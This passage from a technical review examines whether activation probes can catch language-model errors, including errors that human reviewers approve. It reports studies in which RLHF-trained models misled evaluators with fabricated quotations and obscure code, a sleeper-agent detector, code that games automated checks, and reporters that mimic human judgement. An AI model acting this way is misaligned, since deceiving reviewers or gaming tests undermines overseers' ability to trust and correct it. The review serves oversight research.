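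The two studies selected different errors, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict that of Cheang and colleagues, whose probes did badly on the errors that token probability missed. When a model correctly answers "polar bear" six times and then "Arctic fox" after a change of wording, the correct answer competes with the wrong one, and the activations may contain traces of both. An associated error may have no such competitor. If a model said "Chicago" all six times, HACK would classify the question as unknown and leave the error out of its tests of high-certainty errors.

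That exclusion matters because a false answer given in every attempt also has zero semantic entropy, and no other attempt shows that the model can answer correctly. HACK has a category for high-certainty errors where the model lacks the knowledge, which can include false information memorised in training, but it doesn't test detectors on them. Its results are therefore encouraging mainly for mistakes the model makes on one wording of a question and avoids on another. The researchers also had to induce these mistakes, and they acknowledge that errors in normal use may have other causes.

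Running both sorting methods on the same wrong answers could reconcile the studies. If probes do well on associated errors about known questions but badly on those about unknown ones, the competing correct answer is probably what helps them. If they do badly on both, the difference between the studies must come from something else, such as the questions or the way HACK induced the errors.

### Could the answer itself reveal the error?

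Probes may draw on more than the model's recall of the subject. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied probes on 12 open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and reported that the probes use both information that flows from the question to the answer and information from the answer alone.

To tell them apart, they had a probe classify an answer as right or wrong, then classify it again with attention to the key words of the question blocked. They called the case question-anchored if the classification changed and answer-anchored if it didn't. They also replaced the subject of the question with one from another question, which changed the probe's classification much more often in question-anchored cases. Finally, they removed the question and gave the model only its own answer, which hardly changed the probe's scores in answer-anchored cases.

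This suggests that the answer-anchored signal might catch associated errors, since it may differ between a false association and a correct recall even if the flow from question to answer looks the same. It would be a useful complement, but there are reasons to doubt that it works.

The answer-anchored cases mostly involved obscure subjects and had lower accuracy, while associated errors are more common for popular subjects. The signal may therefore be strongest where associated errors are less common. A short answer also has no truth value by itself. "Chicago" is right for the city where Obama taught law and wrong for the city where he was born, so a probe given only this word can't distinguish the two cases. A full-sentence answer, such as "Barack Obama was born in Chicago", does contain the false claim, but it also contains Obama's name, so the model can make the same association there.

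The two groups may also have a simpler explanation. Suppose the probe only detects whether the model is recalling something about the subject, as Cheang and colleagues argue. Blocking the subject would then make every answer look like a guess. The probe would now classify as wrong the answers it had classified as right, and Luo and colleagues would call these question-anchored. Answers it had already classified as wrong would stay that way and count as answer-anchored. The question-anchored group would contain more correct answers and more popular subjects, as it does in their data, without any second source of information. Splitting the cases by the probe's original classification would test this.

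Luo and colleagues improved detection by adjusting how strongly the answer's tokens attended to the question's tokens, depending on which of the two groups the case seemed to belong to. With Llama-3-8B, this raised a probe's AUROC from 0.89 to 0.94 on one set of questions and from 0.70 to 0.79 on Natural Questions. These figures are averages over all errors, so obscure subjects could account for the whole gain. A direct test would apply the improved probe to associated errors alone and check whether it scores above 0.69.

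### Planted errors and the model's own errors

Goel and colleagues reported near-perfect AUROCs for errors they had planted in chains of arithmetic. There were five types of error, including adding instead of multiplying and confusing hours with minutes. Probes trained without one type still detected it with an AUROC of at least 0.91, so they hadn't just learned what each type looks like.

But a probe that finds planted errors can miss errors the model makes itself. Suppose a problem requires 3 × 3 and the researchers have written 6 instead of 9. As the model reads the chain, it can compute 9 from the earlier numbers and represent the mismatch with the written 6 in its activations. A probe that detects mismatches would find this error. Now suppose the model wrote the 6 because it had misread the problem as 3 + 3. Its own calculation also gives 6, so the probe would have no mismatch to detect.

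Some of a model's own errors could resemble planted ones. A model picks its words with some randomness, so it may compute 9 but write 6, then continue from a value that conflicts with its own calculation. The planted-error result gives some reason to expect a signal in the activations for slips like this, although Goel and colleagues didn't test them.

The same probes couldn't predict which planted errors would make the final answer wrong. Goel and colleagues had trained the probes to detect planted errors and reused the probes' scores for this prediction, so the activations may still contain this information. A probe trained to predict wrong final answers might have done better.

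The test was also small. An error counted as spoiling the answer only if the model solved the problem with the correct text and failed with the planted error. Each standard model worked on 86 problems and solved at most 31% of them with the correct text, so no more than about 27 could count. That is too few to exclude an AUROC of 0.6 for any single model. But all five set-ups gave values close to 0.5, which makes a strong signal unlikely.

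These models failed most of the problems even without a planted error, so the planted value often wasn't the reason for a wrong answer. When Goel and colleagues had the models rewrite the step before a flagged one, the probe flagged 32% to 39% of chains instead of 96% to 100%, but the answers didn't become more accurate.

### Wrong turns in long reasoning

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) does test errors that models make themselves, in long solutions to hard mathematics problems. The models were Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, both set to reason at length before answering. To find out why a solution failed, the researchers restarted the model from the problem and from many points in the solution, usually 8 times from each, and counted how often it reached the right answer. They sorted the failures into three types:

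| Type of failure | What happens when the model continues again |
|---|---|
| Capability gap | It almost never succeeds, even from the beginning |
| Single-step failure | It sometimes succeeds up to one step, and almost never after it |
| Near miss | It sometimes succeeds from every point tested |

The researchers trained a correctness probe on other solutions and counted an error as missed if the probe gave the finished solution at least a 50% chance of being right. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe missed 81% of single-step failures, a similar share of capability gaps, and 47% of near misses. After the researchers controlled for length, difficulty and success rate, the difference between single-step failures and near misses shrank to about 12 percentage points for this model and 4 points for the smaller one.

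The probe was thus better at catching errors that the model could easily have avoided, which fits the findings on factual questions. In a near miss, the model could still have reached the correct answer at the end, and its activations may reflect some uncertainty. After a mistake that rules out the correct answer, the model can continue to a false conclusion with little uncertainty. This explanation is a guess, because the restarts show whether the model succeeds, but not whether it keeps giving the same wrong answer.

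The probe's overall AUROC was 0.81. A simpler classifier that used only features of the text, such as how often the solution backtracks, did almost as well, at 0.77 to 0.78.

A probe's training can change which failures it rates as suspicious. The correctness probe rated a random single-step failure as more likely to be right than a random near miss 76% of the time. Another probe, which used the same activations but was trained on the success rates from the restarts, did so only 40% of the time. Some of this difference follows from the labels, since a near miss by definition has a higher success rate at the end. The two probes also differed in design, and the comparison included only wrong solutions. Still, the result shows that when one correctness probe misses an error, the activations may contain useful information that it didn't pick up.

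### Which causes should leave a signal?

These studies used different models, tasks and definitions, and none selected errors by stated confidence. The table therefore gives expectations for a correctness probe when the model states such an error confidently. The causes can overlap. For example, a popular misconception may also be a false association.

| Cause of the error | Is a signal in the activations expected? | Evidence |
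|---|---|---|
| The model guesses about an unfamiliar subject | Yes, though token probability often reveals it too | AUROC of 0.93 for unassociated errors in Cheang and colleagues |
| The model knows the answer, but the wording of the question leads it astray | Probably | Probes did almost as well on high-certainty errors as on others in Simhi and colleagues |
| The model computes one value and writes another | Probably, but untested | AUROC above 0.98 for planted errors in Goel and colleagues |
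| The reasoning fails, but the model could still have reached the right answer | Sometimes | 47% missed at 8 billion parameters in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes* |
| The reasoning takes a wrong turn it can't recover from, or the problem is too hard | Often not | About 80% missed in the same study |
| The model has a strong false association with a familiar subject | Weak at best | AUROC of 0.63 to 0.69 for associated errors in Cheang and colleagues |
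| The model learned a widespread misconception and always repeats it | Probably not, but untested | Simhi and colleagues left out questions that the model always got wrong |

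## Do probes catch errors that have already convinced people?

Experiments so far have tested probes on errors that no reviewer had read and approved. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people review models' answers and also tested a detector that reads activations. The people approved many wrong answers, and the detector did little better than chance. This result doesn't settle the question, because the detector wasn't a correctness probe and later work found serious problems with how the researchers trained the models.

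### Training a model for approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve wrong answers, this training can reward answers that only look right.

Wen and colleagues tried this on two open models with 7 billion parameters each, which are small and old by now. Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to each question about a long passage from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice. DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs for problems from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average.

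For the questions, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of answers to this kind of question, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two models. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

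Thirty-five freelancers judged answers to the questions, and 10 students with Python experience judged the programs. The freelancers had 3 minutes per question and could read the passage, while the students had 10 minutes per program and could run it. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version had produced them. An output counted as approved if the evaluator gave it more than a 50% chance of being right.

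| Set-up | Wrong outputs approved | Change in approval of all outputs | Evaluators' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. The figures for wrong outputs cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so they aren't due to a different mix of questions. Evaluators choosing at random between two answers would approve about half of the wrong ones, so rates of 65% and 70% suggest that the arguments persuaded them. They also put in at least as much effort after RLHF, using the full three minutes on questions for both versions and spending slightly longer on programs (558 seconds, up from 540).

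In one example, the trained model chose the wrong answer to a question about open-access publishing and backed it with a fabricated quotation full of economic figures. An evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". In the programming task, the trained model wrote code that was harder to follow, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test the evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The program that the model's earlier version wrote for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clearer structure made the mistake easy to find.

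Wen and colleagues also trained the models with a reward for correct outputs. On a sample of 160 questions, accuracy rose, and people's approval of wrong outputs rose much less than with the flawed rewards. The flaws in those rewards therefore seem to have caused much of the persuasion.

### A detector built for a different job

The detector came from earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024). They recorded a model's activations for two short texts. In both, someone asks an assistant whether it is a helpful AI, and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Subtracting one activation from the other gives a direction:

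d = h(no) − h(yes)

An output's score is d · h, which measures how far its activation h lies along the direction d. MacDiarmid and colleagues built this probe to catch a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. The probe achieved an AUROC of 0.993.

Wen and colleagues replaced the subtraction with a small neural network. The detector still worked well on the sleeper agent, but on their own RLHF-trained model it was "not much better than random guessing". They tried many settings and reported the best result, so a poor choice of settings is unlikely to explain the failure.

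But the two training texts contain no information about whether a program or an answer is right. The detector may work on the sleeper agent because the trigger switches the model between two kinds of behaviour and the activations reflect the switch. An RLHF-trained model has no such trigger and may produce right and wrong programs in much the same way. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the earlier distinction between lies and errors.

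A correctness probe would instead learn from programs labelled by whether they pass the benchmark's tests. Wen and colleagues don't report trying one, but a later result suggests that it could have done better. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes work by Taufeeque and colleagues on models trained with automatically checked rewards, some of which learned to write code that games the check. A probe trained for that task still separated this code from honest code, while general deception probes did much worse. The code resembles Wen and colleagues' programs, which passed the easy tests and failed the rest. However, labelling code as gaming a check is different from labelling it as wrong, and the paper's description of the work doesn't mention human reviewers.

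*Honesty Is a Race* also reports that a probe could still read the truth from the activations of models that gave the same verdict every time after reinforcement learning. Training can therefore make a model's answers useless without removing the signal from its activations.

Wen and colleagues also don't report the detector's result separately for the wrong outputs that evaluators approved. Their sample seems to have contained about 100 questions per set-up that both versions of the model got wrong. At the reported rates, evaluators approved roughly 48 to 70 of the trained model's answers to these questions. With that many approved errors and a similar number of approved right answers, an AUROC of 0.70 would have a 95% interval of about 0.60 to 0.80, which is rough but informative.

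### A model that couldn't see most of the passage

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-ran part of the study and found that its code cut the passages too short. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, but Llama-2 was given only about the first 480 in training. According to GPT-4o, which they used as a judge, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could only reward an argument for sounding right.

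Under these conditions, a model can learn to persuade but not to be right. In the re-run, the trained models each gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general reward with the full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer went up while accuracy went down. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to guessing, yet the reward still didn't go up while accuracy went down. The missing text explains why the model couldn't learn the task, but perhaps not all of the original result.

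They repeated only one of the three set-ups and had no human evaluators, so nobody knows how often people would approve errors from the repaired model. The issue was smaller for the programs. The code cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

In a reply included in a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original authors point out that cutting long inputs is common in reinforcement learning software, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who don't have time to check a long document. The second point is reasonable, since many reviewers lack that time, but it doesn't explain why the model answering the question should be missing the passage too.

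The dispute is mainly about whether ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. The evaluators had the passage and approved those wrong answers, so the study still provides a set of convincing errors. These errors are unusual, though, because many are probably guesses that the model supported with an argument.

Guessing also limits the detector, because a model's activations can't show which of its guesses happened to be right. Suppose 13% of questions are answerable from the shortened passage and the model guesses on the other 87%, getting half of those right. A detector that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones on the answerable questions would still do no better than chance among the guesses, so its overall AUROC would be at most about 0.62.

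So for questions like these, a correctness probe might have failed too. Chandna and colleagues don't report repeating the detector test, so this is an inference. The inference also applies much less to the programs, since most of the problem descriptions were complete.

### Why a probe might see what reviewers miss

With no direct test, the case for probes rests on an argument about where the two kinds of failure come from:

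1. A reviewer judges the text of an output, plus whatever else there is time to check.
2. Whatever misleads the reviewer, such as a fabricated quotation, is therefore mostly in the text.
3. A probe reads activations, which also carry information about how the model produced the text.
4. That information differs between right and wrong outputs, even among outputs that convince reviewers.
5. So the probe and the reviewer fail for different reasons, and the probe will catch some of the errors that the reviewer approves.

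The first two steps seem fine. The third is true but a little misleading, because activations also reflect the text itself. In ordinary training data, long, consistent arguments may be right more often than short, muddled ones. A probe trained on that data could learn to give long, consistent arguments low error scores, and would then be misled by the same features as the reviewer.

The fourth step matters most. In the open-access example, inventing a quotation probably produces different activations from copying one out of the passage. But Wen and colleagues say their models tended to fabricate evidence for whichever answer they chose. If so, many right answers also came with invented quotations, and a probe that detects invention would flag those as well. An expert might find those flags useful, but they would count as false alarms in a test of correctness.

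Even if the fourth step holds, the fifth doesn't establish how many of the approved errors the probe will catch. The probe and the reviewer could fail for different reasons and still often fail on the same questions, because a hard question can make both more likely to fail.

### Why both might miss the same error

The opposing argument is that people and models learn many of the same associations. For example, the association between Obama and Chicago makes the false claim that he was born there plausible to a reviewer, and also makes the model process the claim much like a fact. The errors that most easily convince people would then be the hardest for a probe to detect.

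Probes had AUROCs of only 0.63 to 0.69 on Cheang and colleagues' associated errors, which supports the part of the argument about models. No one seems to have tested the part about people, so the argument as a whole is an inference.

Reviewers may also approve a model's guess, such as an invented birth date for someone obscure, simply because nothing looks wrong. Probes detected guesses like this with an AUROC of 0.93. How much the shared association matters therefore depends on how much more often reviewers approve errors based on it than they approve guesses.

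Cheang and colleagues' figures for Llama-3-8B allow a rough calculation. Suppose reviewers approve 80% of associated errors and 40% of guesses, and that a single probe could match both AUROCs, 0.69 and 0.93:

| Questions | Associated share of all errors | Associated share of approved errors | Probe's AUROC, all errors → approved errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All people in the dataset | 16% | 28% | 0.89 → 0.86 |
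| The most popular people | 29% | 45% | 0.86 → 0.82 |

The approval rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that approval doesn't otherwise affect the probe's scores. Even so, the drop is smaller than one might expect from the argument. Reviewers who are twice as likely to approve associated errors as guesses still approve many guesses, and the probe can catch many of those.

The drop would be larger among confident errors. Token probability separated guesses from right answers quite well but couldn't separate associated errors from right answers, so keeping only the errors with high token probability removes mostly guesses. If stated confidence works the same way, which is also untested, shared misses would include a higher proportion of associated errors than either confident errors or approved errors alone. If all shared misses were associated errors, the probe's AUROC would be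 0.69.

### When the labels come from convinced reviewers

The probes discussed so far were trained on accurate labels. In many workplaces, though, the only record of whether an output was right is a reviewer's verdict, so any error the reviewer approved is labelled as correct.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible action. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of the diamond. To find out what really happened, the developers train a second component, the "reporter", to answer questions using the system's internal computation. The reporter has the same role as a probe but can be much more complex.

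People supply the training answers, and the reporter can learn to match them in two ways. A "direct translator" reports what the system's internal computation implies about the diamond. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe. If people ever give wrong answers, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces their mistakes.

The same thing can happen with a small set of labels. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 600 are right and 400 are wrong. Reviewers approve all the right ones and reject 300 of the wrong ones. The other 100 contain a convincing false claim, and the reviewers approve them. So 10% of the labels are wrong, all for the same reason. Compare a probe that detects falsehood perfectly with one that perfectly predicts what reviewers reject:

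| | Falsehood probe | Reviewer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the reviewers' labels | 900 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Agrees with the truth | 1,000 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Flags the approved errors | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Lowest average penalty in training | 0.22 | 0 |

The penalty is the one used to fit a logistic regression. A quarter of the outputs that the falsehood probe flags carry the label "right", so the score that minimises the penalty on them is 0.75. Training will therefore favour the reviewer probe if the activations contain the information needed to predict the reviewers' labels. Tested against those labels, the reviewer probe has an AUROC of 1.0. Tested against the truth, it still gets 0.875, even though it misses every error the reviewers missed.

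Systematic labeling mistakes are the danger. If the same number of labels were wrong at random, nothing in the activations would predict which ones, and the falsehood probe would fit best. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) therefore uses 12 datasets with untruthful labels designed to look like plausible mistakes rather than random noise.

A linear probe can't simulate a reviewer, so it can learn to predict approval only if something close to that prediction is already easy to read from the activations. That seems possible, since Farquhar and colleagues' unsupervised methods picked up the opinion of an expert called Alice. It may be even more likely in a model trained to win approval, because predicting approval helps such a model get reward.

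### Using answers that someone can check

Training the probe only where the right answer is known can still produce the human simulator instead of the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which people make no mistakes on the training questions, so the two give the same answers there and the labels fit both equally well. In the example above, removing the 100 convincing errors leaves 900 outputs on which both probes are always right.

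Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a formal version of this for models trained to answer questions. If the evaluator of the answers makes mistakes that the model can learn to predict, a model that does as well as possible in training will reproduce the evaluator's judgements. Training may still produce such a model if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In one example, a model is trained on an engineer's labels to predict whether code is correct, and is then given code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

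The proof covers training that depends only on a model's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues defer feedback based on a model's internals to future work, so the result applies to probes only by analogy. The proof also shows that training can go wrong but does not establish how often it will.

The reply works better if "checkable" includes errors that reviewers miss but tests can catch. The tests in APPS expose wrong programs that evaluators had approved after ten minutes. If the training data includes such programs, correctly labeled as wrong, the falsehood probe agrees with all 1,000 labels in the example and the reviewer probe with only 900, so training should favor the falsehood probe. The approved errors are the most valuable training examples because they distinguish the two probes, and removing them because reviewers disagreed with the answer key would discard that evidence.

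Answer keys contain mistakes too. The key for QuALITY comes from three to five people working without a time limit. They are more careful than a hurried reviewer but could still share a misconception.

Even with correct labels, a probe may learn which answers are unlikely or which questions are hard. To reduce that risk, *Inside-Out* (2025) trains its probe on right and wrong answers to questions where the model mostly knows the answer. The paper didn't test whether training on other data would have caused these problems. Its approach also leaves out questions that the model always gets wrong, where shared misconceptions may be most likely.

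Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the damage when only reviewers' verdicts are available. One is to penalise an answer only when the reviewer is confident it's worse than an alternative. Another is to have an AI critic point out possible mistakes before the reviewer decides. A third is to find the few training examples that most affect the reporter's behaviour and recheck or drop them.

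The reviewer's confidence may not help much in catching persuasive errors. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering task, evaluators approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence after the model was trained with RLHF than before. A critic seems more promising because it could give the reviewer a reason to doubt an answer that looked fine. But a critic based on a similar model may make the same error. Gemma, for example, endorsed 59% of its own wrong answers when asked to check them.

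Some work can't be checked reliably, however long the check takes. A probe for that work has to be trained on other tasks, and whether it still detects errors when moved from those tasks to this work is a separate question.

### No study combines all three measures

There doesn't seem to be a published study that records a model's stated confidence, a reviewer's verdict and a correctness probe's score for the same outputs. These come closest:

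| Study | Stated confidence | People's judgements | Reading of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Yes | No | Probe for planted errors |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Yes | No | Probes for the model's own check and its corrections |
| Wen and colleagues | No | Verdicts on the model's outputs | Detector for intended misbehaviour |
| Shi and colleagues | Yes, for Sonnet and Gemini | Answers, with and without AI help | Probe on a small Qwen model |

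Wen and colleagues have the most relevant human data, because their evaluators read each output and decided whether to approve it. The benchmarks supply the right answers, and both models are open, so someone could train a correctness probe and test it on the errors those evaluators approved. The programs would be the better place to start, since the model could at least read most of the problems.

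## Do probes still work on new subjects and harder tasks?

Researchers usually test a correctness probe on questions much like the ones in its training data. Anyone who used the probe at work would soon give it something else. A **distribution shift** is a difference of this kind, between a probe's training data and the data people later use it on. Suppose a probe has learned from short English questions about where famous people were born. Its work could change in four ways:

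| Shift | What the probe gets instead |
|---|---|
| New subject | Questions about drug doses |
| New wording | The same birthplace questions in French, or full of typos |
| Harder task | "How many of these five presidents were born in Virginia?" |
| New kind of falsehood | The user says that Obama was born in Chicago, and the model agrees |

Real work often combines new subjects with harder tasks, and a probe can fail there for two reasons. Its weights may be wrong for the new data even though the activations still separate right answers from wrong ones. Refitting the probe on new labels will then solve the problem. Or the activations may separate right answers from wrong ones less clearly, which limits how much refitting can help.

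### New subjects

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on RAGTruth, a dataset of responses in which models used a supplied source to answer questions, summarise texts or turn structured data into prose. Human annotators marked the responses that contained hallucinations, here mostly claims that the source doesn't support.

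Published detectors that read a model's internals had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.75 on responses from Llama-2-7B. Dubanowska and colleagues built a "naïve classifier" that ignores the response and the activations and flags everything from the structured-data task, and it had an AUROC of 0.71.

The paper's figures imply that 82% of the structured-data responses in the test set contained a hallucination, compared with 35% of the answers and 34% of the summaries. Flagging every structured-data response therefore catches 54% of all hallucinations and wrongly flags only 12% of the good responses. The AUROC of a yes-or-no detector is the average of the share of hallucinations it catches (54%) and the share of good responses it does not flag (88%), so this rule scores 0.71. A linear probe could also identify the structured-data task perfectly from the activations. So a detector can get a respectable score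 on this dataset by recognising the format of the request, much as the probes in earlier experiments could by recognising hard questions.

Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. A logistic regression probe's AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.51, and four other detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.55. Probes trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another did no better, with AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.56. But those probes scored only 0.56 to 0.60 even on the task they were trained on, so this second result is better evidence that the probes were weak than that a good probe would fail to transfer.

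In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had more success by starting with cleaner data. They trained probes on simple true and false statements about six topics, such as cities, inventors and Spanish translations. Then they applied one of the probes to Llama-3.1-8B's own answers to trivia questions. The model got 55% of these answers right. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those it accepted were right.

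These figures imply that the probe flagged about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones. If its scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is roughly 0.78. This is encouraging because the probe's training data contained no trivia questions, and people had written its false statements for the model to read. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, probes trained on the simple statements tended to beat probes trained on MMLU itself, so clean examples may matter more than examples from the right subject.

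The trivia test was probably easy, though. Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question with a good deal of randomness, so many of the wrong answers were ones to which the model had given a low probability. Token probability might have caught those errors too, but the test didn't include it. Their results on summaries are even less convincing, because the true summaries came from one dataset and the false ones from another, so a probe could have separated them by style.

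What a probe is trained to predict can also affect how well it transfers, since the semantic entropy probes described earlier generalized better to new tasks than correctness probes did.

### New wording

Some early probes failed when statements included the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), as cited by Dubanowska and colleagues, found that one well-known probe did no better than chance on negated statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) traced part of the problem to the layer the probe reads. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Boston is in the United States". In Llama-3.1-8B, probes at layers 4 to 10 ranked negated statements almost perfectly backwards, scoring false ones above true ones, while probes in the middle layers handled them well. The early layers apparently reflect whether the city and the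 country go together, which gives the wrong answer when the sentence contains "not".

Transfer also depends on the model. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary statements transferred to negated ones on all six topics in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct but on none in Llama-2-7B. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar because 0.5 is chance level.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, studied a wider range of changes at FAIR, Meta's AI research lab. They took statements and question-answer pairs from four datasets and added typos or stray punctuation, inverted the word order to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated the text into French and Spanish. For each version, they measured how unfamiliar the text was to the model by its perplexity:

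perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave token i. The perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gives every token 0.1.

With Llama-3.1-8B and simple statements in their original wording, probes separated true from false with an AUROC of at least 0.96. As perplexity rose, the AUROC fell. The same thing happened across ten models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, though at very different rates. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was the least robust and a small Gemma model the most. (Haller and colleagues describe the rates as standardised slopes. Some of them are below −1, which is impossible for a fully standardised slope with one predictor, so they are safer as a ranking than as sizes.)

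Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version of the data instead of transferring an old one, so the fall in AUROC means that the activations separated true from false less clearly. Collecting labels in the new wording therefore wouldn't fully solve the problem. The model's ignorance doesn't seem to explain the decline, which was at least as steep on exam questions that the model answered correctly. Negation was an exception because retrained probes handled it without any loss. The earlier failures on negation therefore came from the old probes' weights.

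Relying on the model's output wouldn't avoid the problem. P(True), the model's own estimate, declined faster than the probes did on the simple statements.

For reviewing a model's own work, typos are probably less of a worry than these results suggest. A model generates text by choosing likely words, so its answers usually have low perplexity. Unfamiliar text would mostly come from the user, for example in a badly scanned contract. Translation is more of a concern, because it lowered the AUROC considerably without making the text measurably less familiar.

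Changing the prompt around a statement can also make a probe less accurate. Poulis and colleagues placed "Is the following correct?" before each statement and refitted their probes. The new weights pointed in a very different direction from the old ones, and the old probes often did worse with the new prompt. A company that edits its system prompt should therefore check its probe again, even if the model's answers look the same. If the probe has become less accurate, it is easy to repair, because the company can run the examples it has already labeled through the model with the new prompt and refit the probe.

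### Harder tasks

To isolate difficulty, Poulis and colleagues kept the subject fixed and increased the number of steps needed to judge a statement. All the factual statements were about which countries cities are in, and half of each kind were false. They trained a probe on each kind of statement and tested it on new statements of the same kind. The main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| What the statement requires | Example | AUROC, same kind of statement |
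|---|---|---|
| One fact | Boston is in the United States | Close to 1 |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Close to 1 |
| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | About 1 |
| Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund | About 0.75 |

A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only about 0.6 on lists of five. In arithmetic, a probe trained on sums with two operations scored about 0.65 on sums with three. The general pattern held in all four models tested, which had 2 to 9 billion parameters.

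The fall from 1 to 0.6 combines both kinds of failure. Training the probe on labelled examples of the harder task recovers only about 0.15, the part lost by moving the probe to that task. The other 0.25 remains, so the activations separate true from false less clearly on the harder task.

Most of the drop appears as soon as the list grows from two cities to three, and results are only slightly worse for lists of four and five. Poulis and colleagues suspect that with two cities the model can take a shortcut by checking each one separately, but with three it has to keep count.

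The signal may be missing because the model never works out whether the statement is true, which leaves the probe nothing to detect. The model reads the statement once and has no chance to count in writing. The experiment doesn't settle this, because Poulis and colleagues leave the link with the models' own performance to future work. A model that writes out its reasoning would give a probe more information, although the probes on long mathematics solutions, discussed earlier, barely outperformed features of the text.

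In 2023, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* had reported much better transfer to harder questions. The researchers fine-tuned models of up to 12 billion parameters to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular mistake if it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the mistake was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. For 37 + 15, a model was trained to accept 52 when the prompt contained "Alice" and 62 when it contained "Bob".

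They trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, using only Alice's prompts, and tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob's. For addition, difficulty meant the size of the smaller number. The best kind of probe had an average AUROC of 0.79 for the correct answer. To put this in context, they compared it with a floor of 0.53, from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and a ceiling of 0.87, from a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts:

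(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

The paper gives 75%, and rounding explains the difference. Without the step from easy to hard questions, the best probe recovered 89%. The average hides a wide range, from 40% on science questions to 92% on whether a city lies in the northern hemisphere. (That leaves out two datasets where the floor and ceiling were too close together for a useful comparison.)

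The model was trained to make these errors, so the result is a poor guide to ordinary ones. The same model answers correctly when the prompt says "Alice", so it can still work out the right answer when it gives Bob's, and that leaves a right answer in its activations for the probe to find. A model that gets a hard question wrong without such training may have no right answer in its activations.

Fine-tuning may also have helped the probe, because it taught the models to judge exactly these kinds of statement. Poulis and colleagues used models without such training. The harder sums also had larger numbers but no extra steps. Together, the two studies suggest that a probe can still work on harder questions as long as the model can answer them in much the same way as easier ones. This is an inference from experiments that differ in several respects, but it fits both sets of results.

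### New kinds of falsehood

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested whether a probe trained on one kind of falsehood detects others. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger model than most in this area, and wrote or collected true and false claims of five types:

| Type | Example of a true claim |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
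| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical (acceptable behaviour counts as true) | Telling a jury the correct information |

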